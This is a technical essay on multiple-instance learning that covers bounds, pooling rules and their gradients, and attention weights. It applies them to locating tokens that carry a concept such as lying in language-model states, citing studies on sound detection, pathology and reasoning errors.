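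The reason for the logarithm is a counting argument. Let d now be the VC dimension of a family of token rules, meaning the largest number of tokens that the family can label in every possible way. By a standard result, such a family can label N tokens in at most (eN/d)^d ways, once N is at least d. A set of m passages with r tokens each contains mr tokens, and two rules that agree on all the tokens also agree on all the passages. The family can therefore label the passages in at most (emr/d)^d ways. To fit any labels at all, including random ones, it would need 2^m ways, which is possible only if

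m ≤ d log₂(emr/d)

Beyond that number of passages, a good fit starts to be evidence of a real pattern. A linear detector that reads a 64-number token state has d = 65. The limit is then about 760 passages of 100 tokens each, or about 1,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, so making passages ten times as long raises the limit by only about a third.

Variation in passage length is not a major obstacle either. The bound uses the length of the longest passage, and Sabato and Tishby give other bounds for cases where only the average length is limited. They also give an efficient learning algorithm that works if a suitable method for single instances already exists. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, later found efficient methods for some specific kinds of detector, again without assuming that the instances in a bag all come from the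 same distribution.

All these guarantees apply to labelling new passages. Sabato and Tishby state that low error on bags does not generally yield a good rule for instances. In their counterexample, every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so every bag is positive and the labels contain no information about which instance is which. A thousand labelled passages may therefore be enough to train a detector of lies without showing which tokens carry the concept.

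### When two tokens always occur together

Suppose that every police interview in a training set contains both a lie and the word "detective", and no other passage contains either. A detector that responds to lies will label every passage correctly, but so will one that responds to "detective" or to both. More passages of the same kind won't help distinguish between them, because all three detectors will give each passage the same label.

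The table shows which rules survive when the training set includes other kinds of passage.

| Passage | True label | Responds to lies | Responds to "detective" | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a lie | Positive | Right | Right | Right |
| Recipe | Negative | Right | Right | Right |
| Letter with a lie | Positive | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Truthful interview | Negative | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

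A letter containing a lie rules out the detector that responds only to the word "detective", but not the one that responds to both "detective" and lies. The truthful interview rules out both. Collecting more varied lies will therefore help the detector miss fewer of them, but the developer also needs truthful passages from the same sources to stop it from responding to the text around the lies.

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, make the same point with pictures of spoons. If every picture of a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear otherwise, nobody can tell from the labels which of the two is the spoon. They turned the remedy into a general condition. For any instance x, let c(x) be the probability that a bag is positive given that x occurs in it. Under the standard assumption, c(x) = 1 for every positive instance. Doran and Ray proved that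 instance labels are learnable if some gap γ > 0 exists such that

c(x) ≤ 1 − γ for every negative instance x

Every bystander must sometimes appear in a negative passage. We no longer need the assumption that instances are independent, which Doran and Ray call unrealistic. Blum and Kalai's setting is a special case in which the gap is (1 − p)^(r − 1) for every bystander. In the interview example, "detective" has a gap of zero.

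### Ranking tokens with copied labels

With enough data, a classifier trained on copied labels will learn to estimate c(x), so it should give carriers a score of 1 and bystanders a lower score. If one token in a hundred is a carrier and each passage has 100 tokens, bystanders will score 0.63. A threshold of one half will then misclassify every bystander as a carrier, but sorting the tokens by score will still put every carrier first.

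This may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. In their musk study, Dietterich and colleagues found that methods that ignored the bags did very poorly. Doran and Ray tested 55 data sets from many domains and found that ordinary supervised methods could rank both instances and bags well. Ranking is less demanding than classification, and the musk study also used a kind of rule that performs badly when some positive labels are wrong.

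If anchoring pulls uniformly on every state in labelled passages and on none in other passages, c(x) is also the fraction of occurrences in which states of type x are pulled. In the clustered example, training would pull a carrier every time and "the" about 0.1% of the time. It would pull a word that appears equally often in truthful and deceptive interviews half the time. States could end up graded by how often they occur near the concept, even if they don't express it. This problem could not arise in the colour experiments, because the labels followed redness directly.

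Doran and Ray point out that instance learning tolerates positive bags that contain no positive instance, since these mislabeled bags only raise c(x) for some bystanders. Systematic false positives are a problem, however. If a virology filter marks every article that mentions malware, c("malware") is 1, and the labels can't be used to distinguish malware from real virology.

False negatives break the rule that carriers never occur in negative passages. If a random 8% of positive passages are labelled and training treats the rest as negative, every c(x) shrinks to 8% of its former value. The tokens stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are harder to measure. Labels that are missing systematically cause much worse errors. A filter that catches only clumsy lies gives skilful ones a c(x) of zero, so a model trained on its labels would rank them below punctuation.

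*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses bags of varying size and goes a step further than ranking. It trains a classifier on the bags, uses it to relabel each instance in the positive bags, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels. This removes many bystanders if the first classifier is roughly right, but if that classifier had learned to pick out "detective", the relabelling would make the mistake permanent.

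### Token states contain their context

The theory so far treats the instances as fixed, but a neural network learns its own features, often using information from the whole bag. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), Jang and Kwon asked which deep-learning designs can learn instance labels as well as bag labels. They concluded that when instances depend on one another, only one of the five designs they considered is suitable. It scores each instance separately and then takes a weighted average of the scores. Information about other instances may influence the weights but not the scores.

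They tested the last point on web-traffic series in which some time points were anomalous. They measured how closely the model's ranking of the time points matched the true ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. The plain design reached 0.68. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier time points. Adding one to the scores lowered the result to 0.52, while adding it only to the weights raised the result to 0.71. Adding position codes to the scores lowered the result to 0.64, while adding them only to the weights raised it to 0.73.

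The experiment is more convincing than the theorems. Jang and Kwon assume that the method can learn bag labels, and their definition of instance error pairs each instance with its bag's label rather than its own hidden label. A method that satisfies this definition must still confuse forks with spoons when the two always occur together, because no way of combining scores can separate them. In the proof for dependent instances, Jang and Kwon also use averages, which they assume are zero, where the inequality they rely on requires bounds on how much each variable can change the result.

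*LadderMIL* (2025) restates one of Jang and Kwon's conditions to argue that its method can learn instances. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a method can meet it and still fail. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) builds on a different framework, by Wang and colleagues, that measures error on the hidden instance labels, which is the right measure for finding carriers.

Even if the theorems are shaky, the warning about context applies to transformers, because attention can copy the fact that red has appeared into the state at the equals sign, or into the last state of a long passage. Such a copy appears only in passages that contain the concept, so its c(x) is 1, the same as for the original carrier. A truthful interview was enough to distinguish "detective" from the real carrier, but no negative passage can distinguish the copy from the original, because none contains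 the copy.

That hardly matters for a monitor, but for anchoring it makes it unclear whether training has moved the representation of red or a record that red occurred earlier. The two could lie in different directions, and deleting the record might leave the representation of red intact.

Labels on shorter stretches of text would help. In a model that reads from left to right, cutting off the end of a passage doesn't change the states before the cut. Under the standard assumption, the label on the opening stretch switches from negative to positive exactly once as the stretch gets longer, at the first carrier. An annotator could find that point in a 1,000-token passage with about ten extra labels by halving the range each time. In the paragraph about Dana, that point would be "repairs". However, the search finds where the text first supports the label, and the model may not represent the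 lie until some tokens later.

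## Soft pooling rules and the training signal they send

A pooling rule connects a label on a whole passage to the states of particular tokens. It combines one score per token into one score for the passage, and the loss compares the passage score with the label. If y_i is the score of token i, y is the passage score and L is the loss, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂y_i = (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂y_i)

The first factor is the same for every token in the passage, so all the differences between tokens come from the second, which is the gradient of the pooling rule. Two rules can give a passage the same score and still train different tokens. The passage score itself is of little use in anchoring, so the choice of rule matters there mainly because of its gradient.

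### Six rules and their gradients

The table assumes n tokens with scores between 0 and 1. The sharpness is β, and w_i stands for exp(βy_i) / Σ exp(βy_j).

| Rule | Passage score y | Gradient ∂y/∂y_i |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ y_j | 1/n |
| Max | the largest y_j | 1 for the top token, 0 for the others |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − Π (1 − y_j) | product of (1 − y_j) over the other tokens |
| Log-sum-exp | (1/β) ln Σ exp(βy_j) | w_i |
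| Mellowmax | (1/β) ln [(1/n) Σ exp(βy_j)] | w_i |
| Linear softmax | Σ y_j² / Σ y_j | (2y_i − y) / Σ y_j |

Max applies the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning to scores instead of labels. Noisy-OR is the probability that at least one token is positive, if each y_i is a probability and the tokens are independent. Linear softmax averages the token scores, weighting each score by itself. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, trace noisy-OR to 1998 and log-sum-exp to 2000. They object that such rules can't adapt to the data, and train a small network to set the weights instead.

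Asadi and Littman (2016) named mellowmax in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, where they needed a way to combine the estimated values of several actions. They showed that it approaches the plain average as β goes to zero and the maximum as β goes to infinity. It differs from log-sum-exp only by the constant ln(n)/β, so the two have the same gradient.

Exponential softmax, a close relative of mellowmax, averages the y_j with the same weights, giving y = Σ w_j y_j. Its gradient with respect to y_i is w_i [1 + β(y_i − y)], which can be negative or greater than 1, whereas mellowmax's gradients lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. In a two-state learning problem, Asadi and Littman found that value estimates based on the exponential average never settled at a sharpness of 16.55, while repeated updates with mellowmax converged quickly.

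### A soft minimum over anchor distances

Anchoring uses distances instead of scores. The distance of a token's state h_i from the anchor v is d_i = 1 − cos(h_i, v). The closest tokens should get most of the pull, so mellowmax needs its signs reversed to become a soft minimum:

D = −(1/β) ln [(1/n) Σ exp(−βd_j)]

Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum in the denominator. Differentiating exp(−βd_i) produces a factor of −β, which cancels the −1/β in front, and the 1/n cancels too. The result is

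∂D/∂d_i = exp(−βd_i) / Σ exp(−βd_j)

Here D is the loss, so this is each token's share of the pull. The shares depend only on the differences between distances, and a token closer than another by Δ gets exp(βΔ) times as much pull.

Suppose the distances in "red + blue = purple" are 0.2, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7 partway through training. At β = 1, the five exponentials are 0.819, 0.368, 0.407, 0.368 and 0.497. They add up to 2.458, so "red" gets 0.819/2.458 of the pull, or one third. At β = 10, it gets 99%. The next table compares this with the other rules, using the cosines (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3) as scores.

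| Rule | red | + | blue | = | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mellowmax, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mellowmax, β = 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Max | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Linear softmax | 0.82 | −0.51 | −0.35 | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Linear softmax is the only one of these rules that pushes bystanders away. In a positive passage, it raises every score above half the pooled score y and lowers every score below it. This would suit anchoring, except that cosines can be negative, and the formula divides by their sum, which can be zero. Rescaling them to (1 + cos)/2 avoids this problem, but a state at right angles to the anchor then scores 0.5. Since y is at most 1, that score is never below y/2, so training would not push the state away.

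The shares also understate how much a soft rule moves bystanders. States in Fraser's transformer always have length 1, so a pull can only turn them, and its turning effect is proportional to the sine of the angle between the state and the anchor. In the example, that sine is 0.6 for "red" and 1 for the plus sign. Multiplying the shares at β = 1 by the sines gives "red" only 23% of the total turning, and "purple" almost as much. If "red" reaches the anchor, its sine is zero and the pull no longer turns it. If the other four tokens are at right angles to the anchor, D is then still 0.70 at β = 1, and training can lower it only by turning the bystanders. At β = 10, D is 0.16 and the pull on each bystander is negligible.

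### How a sharp rule can lock on to the wrong token

All this assumes that "red" is already closest to the anchor. In an untrained network, every distance is near 1 and the ranking is arbitrary. The cosine between two random directions in 64 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.125. A token that is 0.125 closer to the anchor than another gets 1.13 times the other's pull at β = 1, 3.5 times at β = 10 and about 270,000 times at β = 100.

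For five random states, the cosines will typically be around 0.15, 0.06, 0, −0.06 and −0.15, and the token with the highest cosine will be "red" only one time in five. That token gets 23% of the pull at β = 1, barely more than an even share of 20%. It gets 54% at β = 10 and practically all of it at β = 100.

A wrong choice can then reinforce itself, because the token that gets the most pull moves closest to the anchor and gets even more. As a rough model, suppose each token's cosine with the anchor rises in proportion to its share of the pull and nothing else changes it. The equals sign starts at 0.145 and "red" starts at 0. By the time the equals sign reaches the anchor, "red" has reached only 0.03 under the sharp rule (β = 10), but 0.69 under the soft rule (β = 1). The sharp rule therefore anchors the wrong token, while the soft rule moves all five tokens toward the anchor.

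Using many passages doesn't automatically average these errors out. The equals sign starts from the same initial vector in every line, so if that vector is closer to the anchor than the vector for "red" is, a sharp rule will choose the equals sign every time. Repulsion can correct this, because the equals sign also appears in lines without red, where repulsion pushes it away and no anchor term pulls it back. But after a layer of attention, the state at the equals sign may hold a copy of the information about red. Repulsion in lines without red can't remove that copy, because those lines don't contain it.

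McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, point out that scores are essentially random at the start of training, so each update under max pooling depends on a single random instance. They describe max pooling as sensitive to initialisation and generally unstable.

The exponential average adds another source of lock-in. Its gradient contains the extra term βw_i(y_i − y), which strengthens the update to tokens that already score higher than the passage and weakens or reverses it for the others. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* removes this term by treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient, which leaves w_i, the same gradient as mellowmax. In a test on errors in mathematical reasoning, this change raised the average F1 score from 62.5 to 64.3. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it is low if either is low.)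 The gain is modest, and the change removes only part of the feedback, because the weights are still recomputed from the scores at each update.

### Raising the sharpness during training

One compromise is to start with soft pooling and sharpen it later by raising β. While β is low, every token in a labelled line gets some pull toward the anchor, but "red" gets it in every such line and "blue" in only a few. Once "red" leads by more than chance would explain, a higher β can concentrate the pull on it. Sharpening stops the pull on the other tokens but doesn't move them back, so a repulsion term is still needed to push them away from the anchor.

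McFee and colleagues made the sharpness a learned parameter. Their rule, auto-pool, is the exponential average with a separate β for each kind of sound, and each β starts at 1. They tested it on URBAN-SED, a set of 10,000 artificial ten-second street recordings labeled with the exact time of every sound. For most of the ten kinds of sound, auto-pool ended up behaving much like max, but it located sounds better than a model trained with max from the start (F1 of 0.504 against 0.463). The team attributes this to softer pooling early in training and recommends starting β at 0 or 1.

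But auto-pool also became too sharp. A version with an upper limit on β reached 0.533, close to the 0.551 reached by a model trained with exact times. Auto-pool was slightly better than the limited version at deciding whether a recording contained a sound. Training on recording labels optimizes for that decision, and a confident prediction at one moment is enough to make it.

Learning β would work even worse for anchoring. The soft minimum D falls as β rises, unless all the distances are equal, so training could reduce the anchor loss by raising β without moving any states. The sound model also has negative recordings, which penalise a wrong choice, but the anchor term applies only to positive passages. The designer therefore has to set a schedule or a limit for β by hand. Maximum sharpness may not be the right goal either. According to Fraser's progress note on Manifund, only his softest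 mellowmax setting kept colours graded in every run.

### What happens in long passages

Under mean pooling, if two tokens in a 2,000-token passage carry the concept, together they receive 0.1% of the training signal. Max pooling sends the whole signal to one token regardless of passage length, so if ten tokens carry the concept, it trains only one of them at a time.

Soft rules fall in between, and a fixed β becomes softer as passages grow. McFee and colleagues worked out the limit for scores between 0 and 1. The largest possible weight in a bag of n instances is

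e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

At β = 1, this is 40% for five tokens, 2.7% for 100 and 0.27% for 1,000. Solving for β gives the sharpness at which a lone carrier can get a share φ of the pull:

β = ln[φ/(1 − φ)] + ln(n − 1)

A carrier perfectly aligned with the concept direction, among bystanders at right angles to it, needs a sharpness of β = 3.6 to get 90% of the weight in a five-token line, and 9.1 in a passage of 1,000 tokens. If its lead over the bystanders is 0.5 instead of 1, both figures double. The required sharpness grows with the logarithm of length, which is slow enough to be practical. The same dilution occurs in transformer attention heads, which also use softmax weights. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) notes that the largest weight approaches zero as the input grows.

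Long passages also make the start of training harder. Among 1,000 random states in 64 dimensions, the closest to the anchor will typically have a cosine of about 0.4. At β = 9.1 it gets only about 2% of the total pull, but that is 40 times as much as a carrier at right angles to the anchor gets. Real passages repeat words, so they contain fewer independent directions, and their closest chance match will probably have a lower cosine.

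Length causes other errors for classifiers that use the passage score. Log-sum-exp adds ln(n)/β to the score even if every token scores zero, which is 1.4 for 1,000 tokens at β = 5. Mellowmax can score a long passage too low. With one token at 1 and 999 at 0, its passage score at β = 5 is 0.03. Neither error matters for anchoring, because the loss there is D and the constant ln(n)/β has no gradient.

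The problem is worst with noisy-OR. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained speech recognisers on 206 hours of talks, using labels that showed only which phonemes occurred in each utterance. A phoneme is a basic speech sound, such as the "ee" in "extreme". The error rate on test data was 41% with max and 92% with noisy-OR, whose output was mostly blank. A conventional system that also learned from the order of the phonemes had an error rate of 15%.

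One phoneme shows what went wrong. Its score was about 0.02 in all 130 frames (short slices of sound) of an utterance, and noisy-OR turned this into a passage score of

1 − (1 − 0.02)^130 ≈ 0.93

The label was positive and the passage score was already high, so training did little to raise any frame's score. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.003 on every token would be enough to give a passage score of 0.95. Noisy-OR also penalizes false alarms too heavily, because it counts each frame as independent evidence when neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together. In one case, the loss from a false alarm lasting seven frames was 15.5 under max and would have been at least 48 under noisy-OR. The passage scores alone would not have revealed these failures. On recordings of traffic, the two rules were about equally good at naming the sounds (F1 of 50.1 for max and 49.6 for noisy-OR), but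 max was clearly better at locating them.

### Five rules compared on sound recordings

The same team then tested more rules on the traffic task in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018). They trained one network design on 50,030 ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos. The labels named which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds occurred in each excerpt but not when. The network produced ten scores per second, so each bag had 100 instances. The test set was 488 separate excerpts in which people had marked the times.

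The table gives the results, in per cent, for locating sounds to within one second. Precision is the share of detections that were right, and recall is the share of true sounds that the network found. The error rate is the number of misses, false alarms and confusions between sounds, divided by the number of true sounds, so it can exceed 100%.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
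| Max | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7 |
| Mean | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9 |
| Linear softmax | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Exponential softmax | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6 |
| Learned attention weights | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5 |

Each rule's errors match its gradient. Max trains one frame per recording, so it misses the rest of a long sound. The mean raises every frame of a positive recording, which produces false alarms. Wang and colleagues illustrate these false alarms with a recording of speech and a bicycle but no bus. All five networks correctly classified the whole recording as having no bus. Under the mean, exponential softmax and attention, some frames still scored above the threshold for "bus", but low scores in other frames kept the recording's score down. Linear softmax was the only rule with a reasonable balance between misses and false alarms. *Power pooling* (2020), which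 proposes a rule that adapts to each kind of sound, attributes linear softmax's success to the mixed signs of its gradient.

Linear softmax also sharpens without a schedule. When all scores are equal, its gradient is 1/n for every frame, the same as the mean's. It starts to push low-scoring frames down only after the scores have spread apart.

The evidence that linear softmax is the best rule is weaker than it appears from the table. Each rule has one score, with no spread across repeated runs, and linear softmax leads exponential softmax by less than one point in F1. When the team trained a larger network on two million recordings and tested it on the same task, the mean had the highest F1 (46.8 against 45.4). Linear softmax still had the lowest error rate (78.9%, against 81.5% for max and 101.8% for the mean).

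The test of exponential softmax was also poor. Its sharpness was fixed at 1, so with 100 frames the formula above limits any single weight to 2.7%, compared with 1% for equal weights. The rule was therefore nearly a mean, and its result is not evidence against sharper soft rules.

The best rule also depends on how much of the recording a sound fills. Traffic sounds typically last at least 40% of an excerpt, which favours averaging. McFee and colleagues found an even larger advantage for averaging in music, where an instrument usually plays for the whole ten seconds. The mean located instruments with an F1 of 0.655, against 0.437 for max and 0.675 for training with exact times. In the artificial street recordings, where each sound lasts at most three seconds, max beat the mean by 0.463 to 0.408. On traffic sounds, auto-pool likewise learned a high sharpness for screams and air horns and a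 low one for passing buses. A concept carried by two tokens in 2,000 is far sparser than any of these sounds, so the good results of averaging in sound are unlikely to apply to it.

### A comparison on reasoning chains

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* offers a comparison on text. Its bags are step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the task is to find the first wrong step using training labels that indicate only whether a solution contains an error. A language model reads the solution, and a small classifier scores the model's state at the end of each step. Each instance is therefore the solution up to the end of a step, so every instance after the first error is also positive.

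Under max pooling, performance rose at first and then fell, and the trained model gave scores near zero to every step except the last. The state at the last step contains enough information to label the whole solution, so also finding the earlier errors doesn't lower the loss. With a soft rule, it does. For example, under the exponential average with β = 5, a ten-step solution that goes wrong at step six gets a passage score of 0.943 if the last step scores 1 and the others score 0. If all five steps from the error onward score 1, the passage score rises to 0.993 and the loss falls from 0.059 to 0.007.

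Soft pooling rewards finding every carrier, but it would also reward false carriers if nothing penalised them. The paper proves that with high enough sharpness, the true instance labels are the unique minimum of the expected loss. The proof requires a version of Doran and Ray's condition that every bystander must sometimes occur in a negative passage, and it doesn't show that training reaches the minimum. The guarantee does not carry over to anchoring's pull, which has no negative passages, so repulsion has to penalise false carriers instead.

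To compare pooling rules, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 solutions, half of them containing an error. The exponential average at β = 5 beat averaging the scores, averaging the states and two kinds of learned weights, and it performed nearly as well as a model trained with a label on every step. Higher and lower values of β did worse. The exponential average also tolerated some false negatives. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

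The solutions usually had at most a few dozen steps, and the paper doesn't show whether the rule would work in bags of hundreds or thousands. The best sharpness ranged from 1 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a different set of solutions to 33 on questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics. The team needed examples with labelled steps to choose these values, because labels on whole solutions can't show whether a model has found the right step. McFee and colleagues likewise advise tuning their rule on recordings labelled with exact times. For anchoring, a developer would need at least a small set of passages with known carrier tokens, but people may be unable to agree on which tokens carry a concept such as lying.

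## Attention pooling and whether its weights locate a concept

Max, mellowmax and the other fixed rules compute each token's share of the training signal from its score. Attention pooling instead learns the shares, using a small network that assigns each token a weight based on its state. Ilse and colleagues, whose 2018 design became popular in medical imaging, also proposed using the weights to show which instances triggered the label. If that worked for language models, a developer could train a classifier on passage labels, find the tokens with the highest weights and anchor those.

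### How the layer works

For token k with state h_k, the layer computes

e_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k)

a_k = exp(e_k) / Σ exp(e_j)

z = Σ a_k h_k

Training sets the matrix V and the vector w, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The weights a_k are positive and add up to 1, so z is a weighted average of the states. A classifier then turns z into a score for the passage.

For small inputs tanh is almost a straight line, which might limit the patterns the layer can pick out. Ilse and colleagues therefore added a gated variant, with a second learned matrix U:

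e_k = wᵀ [tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigmoid(U h_k)]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the sigmoid gives factors between 0 and 1.

Max and mellowmax combine token scores, but this layer combines the token states and scores only the result. The advantage is that the passage score doesn't depend on a token classifier trained without token labels. The drawback is that individual tokens get no scores, and Ilse and colleagues offer the attention weights as a proxy. Other designs use both token scores and attention weights. For example, *Attention Awareness Multiple Instance Neural Network* (Yi and Zhou, 2022) scores each instance first, then uses attention weights to average the scores.

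Ilse and colleagues tested their layer on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. With 50 to 150 training bags of about ten digits each, it classified new bags clearly better than max or mean pooling, but the gap closed as the number of training bags grew. On 100 images of colon tissue it was 90.4% accurate, against 86.0% for a plain average of the vectors and 84.2% for the maximum of the instance scores. On 58 breast images the gated variant and the plain average performed about equally (AUROC of 0.799 and 0.796). They gave much less evidence about location, all of it example pictures. In one bag of 13 digits every 9 had a high weight, and on a colon image the weights visibly matched the cells of the relevant type.

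An attention pooling layer computes one set of weights for the whole passage, uses them to average the token states, and passes the average to a classifier. An attention head inside a transformer instead computes a separate set of weights for every token and adds what it collects to that token's state, so later layers read a changed state. A developer can remove the pooling layer after training without affecting the language model's output. The attention heads have already mixed information between tokens by the time the pooling layer averages their states.

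### The argument from weights to carriers

The claim that high weights mark the carriers rests on four premises:

- the passage score depends mainly on the tokens with high weights;
- those tokens count in favour of the label;
- every carrier gets a high weight;
- a state that counts in favour of the label represents the concept itself, rather than a record that the concept occurred elsewhere.

The simplest case to check is a linear classifier, which scores the passage as y = u · z for some learned vector u. (A constant term would change nothing here.) Because z is a weighted average, the passage score splits into one contribution per token:

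y = Σ a_k s_k, where s_k = u · h_k

The weight is only one of the two factors in each contribution. The table uses invented numbers for the paragraph about Dana's car and the label "contains a lie".

| Token | Weight a | Score s | Contribution a × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "repairs" | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| final full stop | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 |
| all others | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.6, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.83, so the classifier is right about the passage. But the token with the highest weight counts against the label. The full stop is as strong a sign of the lie as "repairs" but has only a sixth of the weight.

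Training can easily produce such a pattern. The gradient of the passage score with respect to a token's attention score is

∂y/∂e_k = a_k (s_k − y)

Training raises y in a lying passage, so attention moves towards tokens that score higher than the passage as a whole; in an honest passage, it moves towards tokens that score lower. If exact dates help the classifier recognise honest passages, "May" will attract attention there. Because e_k depends only on the token's own state, the same state will also have a high e_k in a lie.

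### Evidence against the label

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, tested how much the missing sign matters. They built three tasks from bags of handwritten digits in which some digits count for a label and others against it:

- in 4-Bags, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither;
- in Pos-Neg, a bag is positive if it has more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9;
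- in Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4.

They trained Ilse and colleagues' design on each task, then compared several ways of scoring the digits. Their measure averages how well the highest scores pick out the digits that support the label and how well the lowest scores pick out those that oppose it. A perfect method gets 1.

| Task | AUROC on bags | Random scores | Attention weights | Each digit alone | Relevance propagation |
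|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Pos-Neg | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Adjacent Pairs | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The model classified the 4-Bags test perfectly, but its attention weights were poor at identifying the digits responsible. On Pos-Neg, they were barely better than chance.

Relevance propagation starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer, in proportion to what each one contributed. With a linear classifier this gives exactly a_k s_k, the last column of the table about Dana. The "each digit alone" method runs the model on a bag with a single digit. That digit's weight is then 1, so a linear classifier gives s_k. Using the classifier's score alone therefore worked far better than using the weights alone.

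The measure puts attention at a disadvantage, because half of it concerns evidence against the label, which attention's positive weights can't express. When a label follows the standard assumption, nothing in a passage should count against it, so attention might do better. Hense and colleagues' results on pathology slides partly support this. They deleted the patches of each slide in order of weight, highest first, and tracked how fast the model's prediction fell. The area under that curve is low if the weights reflect what the model relied on. For finding tumours in lymph nodes, a task close to the standard assumption, the area was 0.65 for attention, 0.94 for a random order and 0.51 for relevance propagation. For predicting a viral infection from a tumour's appearance, it was 0.94 for attention, 0.97 for a random order and 0.71 for relevance propagation.

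A larger follow-up, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. It compared six methods on ten pathology datasets and found that attention maps were unfaithful to the model in almost all cases. Scoring each patch alone was among the three best methods.

Deletion tests like these measure whether a map matches what the model used, but the model may have used something other than the concept. For example, if a lie detector responds to the word "detective", a perfectly faithful map would highlight that word.

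### A shortcut through the negative passages

Under the standard assumption, only the presence of a carrier can make a passage positive. Attention pooling doesn't enforce this, and *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) describes a test for whether a model follows the assumption. The test uses bags of vectors, each with 16 numbers. All bags include background vectors centred on zero, and positive bags also include one to four vectors from two slightly different distributions. During training, every negative bag also contains an easily detected marker, a vector with values around −10. In the test bags, the marker appears in the positive bags instead. This change would not affect a model that had learned to detect the vectors that make a bag positive.

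After training on 100,000 bags, Ilse and colleagues' layer had an AUROC of 1.000 on the training data and 0.000 on the test data. It ranked every positive test bag below every negative one, so it had evidently learned that a bag is positive when the marker is absent. Three other popular designs failed in the same way. An older network that scores each vector separately and takes the maximum had a test AUROC of 1.000.

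Raff and Holt examined bag predictions, not weights, but their work has a fairly clear implication for location. Suppose every honest passage in a training set ends with the word "verified". A classifier with a pooling layer could learn to detect "verified" and label every passage without it a lie. It would label the paragraph about Dana correctly, because the word doesn't appear there, but the highest weight would fall on a token unrelated to lying.

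The layer doesn't always take a shortcut. It scored 1.000 on the test data in another of Raff and Holt's tests, where a positive bag had to contain two kinds of vector and the negative bags again had the marker. The positive vectors in that test were tightly clustered and easier to recognise. Lies are probably harder to recognise than accidental features of honest text, so the test that the layer failed seems the closer parallel.

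### Carriers without weight

In the Dana example, "repairs" and the full stop both score 6. If they shared all the weight, the passage score would be 6 however they divided it. The gradient a_k (s_k − y) would then be zero for both, so training on passage labels does not favour an even split over one that ignores the full stop. Two identical states always get the same weight, but attention can ignore one of two carriers whose states differ, such as a crude lie and a subtle one in the same passage.

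Rymarczyk, Borowa and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Self-Attention for Weakly-supervised Image Classification using Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, found something similar even when the label depended on two digits. A bag was positive only if it contained both a 9 and a 7. Plain attention pooling gave a high weight to only one of the two digits, and it misclassified the positive bag they show as an example.

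To fix this, they added a self-attention layer before the pooling layer. Self-attention adds information from the whole bag to each digit's vector, much as a transformer does with tokens. The 9s and 7s then raised each other's weights, and the model classified bags more accurately. But the vector at a 9 now also contained information about the 7, so a high weight there might not reflect the 9 alone.

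The same team shows a negative bag with a 7 and no 9. The plain layer gave the 7 a weight of 0.38 and wrongly classified the bag as positive. With self-attention, the model classified the bag correctly but gave its highest weight, 0.23, to a zero. Because the weights must add up to 1, some instance gets the highest weight even in a bag that doesn't contain the concept.

### Weights compared with known labels

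Some medical datasets include expert labels for individual instances, so researchers can compare the weights with those labels. *SGPMIL* (2025) did so for Ilse and colleagues' layer on two sets of tissue slides. The weights ranked patches with an AUROC of 0.910 on the lymph-node tumours and 0.560 on the other set, BRACS, which is only slightly better than chance.

Attention weights that rank patches well can still miss some of the relevant ones. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) shows attention maps from several methods for one of the lymph-node slides. None covers the whole cancerous area, and some healthy patches also have high weights. The paper's own method, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution, makes similar mistakes, but its distributions tend to be wide where it is wrong. A developer applying the method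 to tokens could at least use that width to decide which ones to leave alone.

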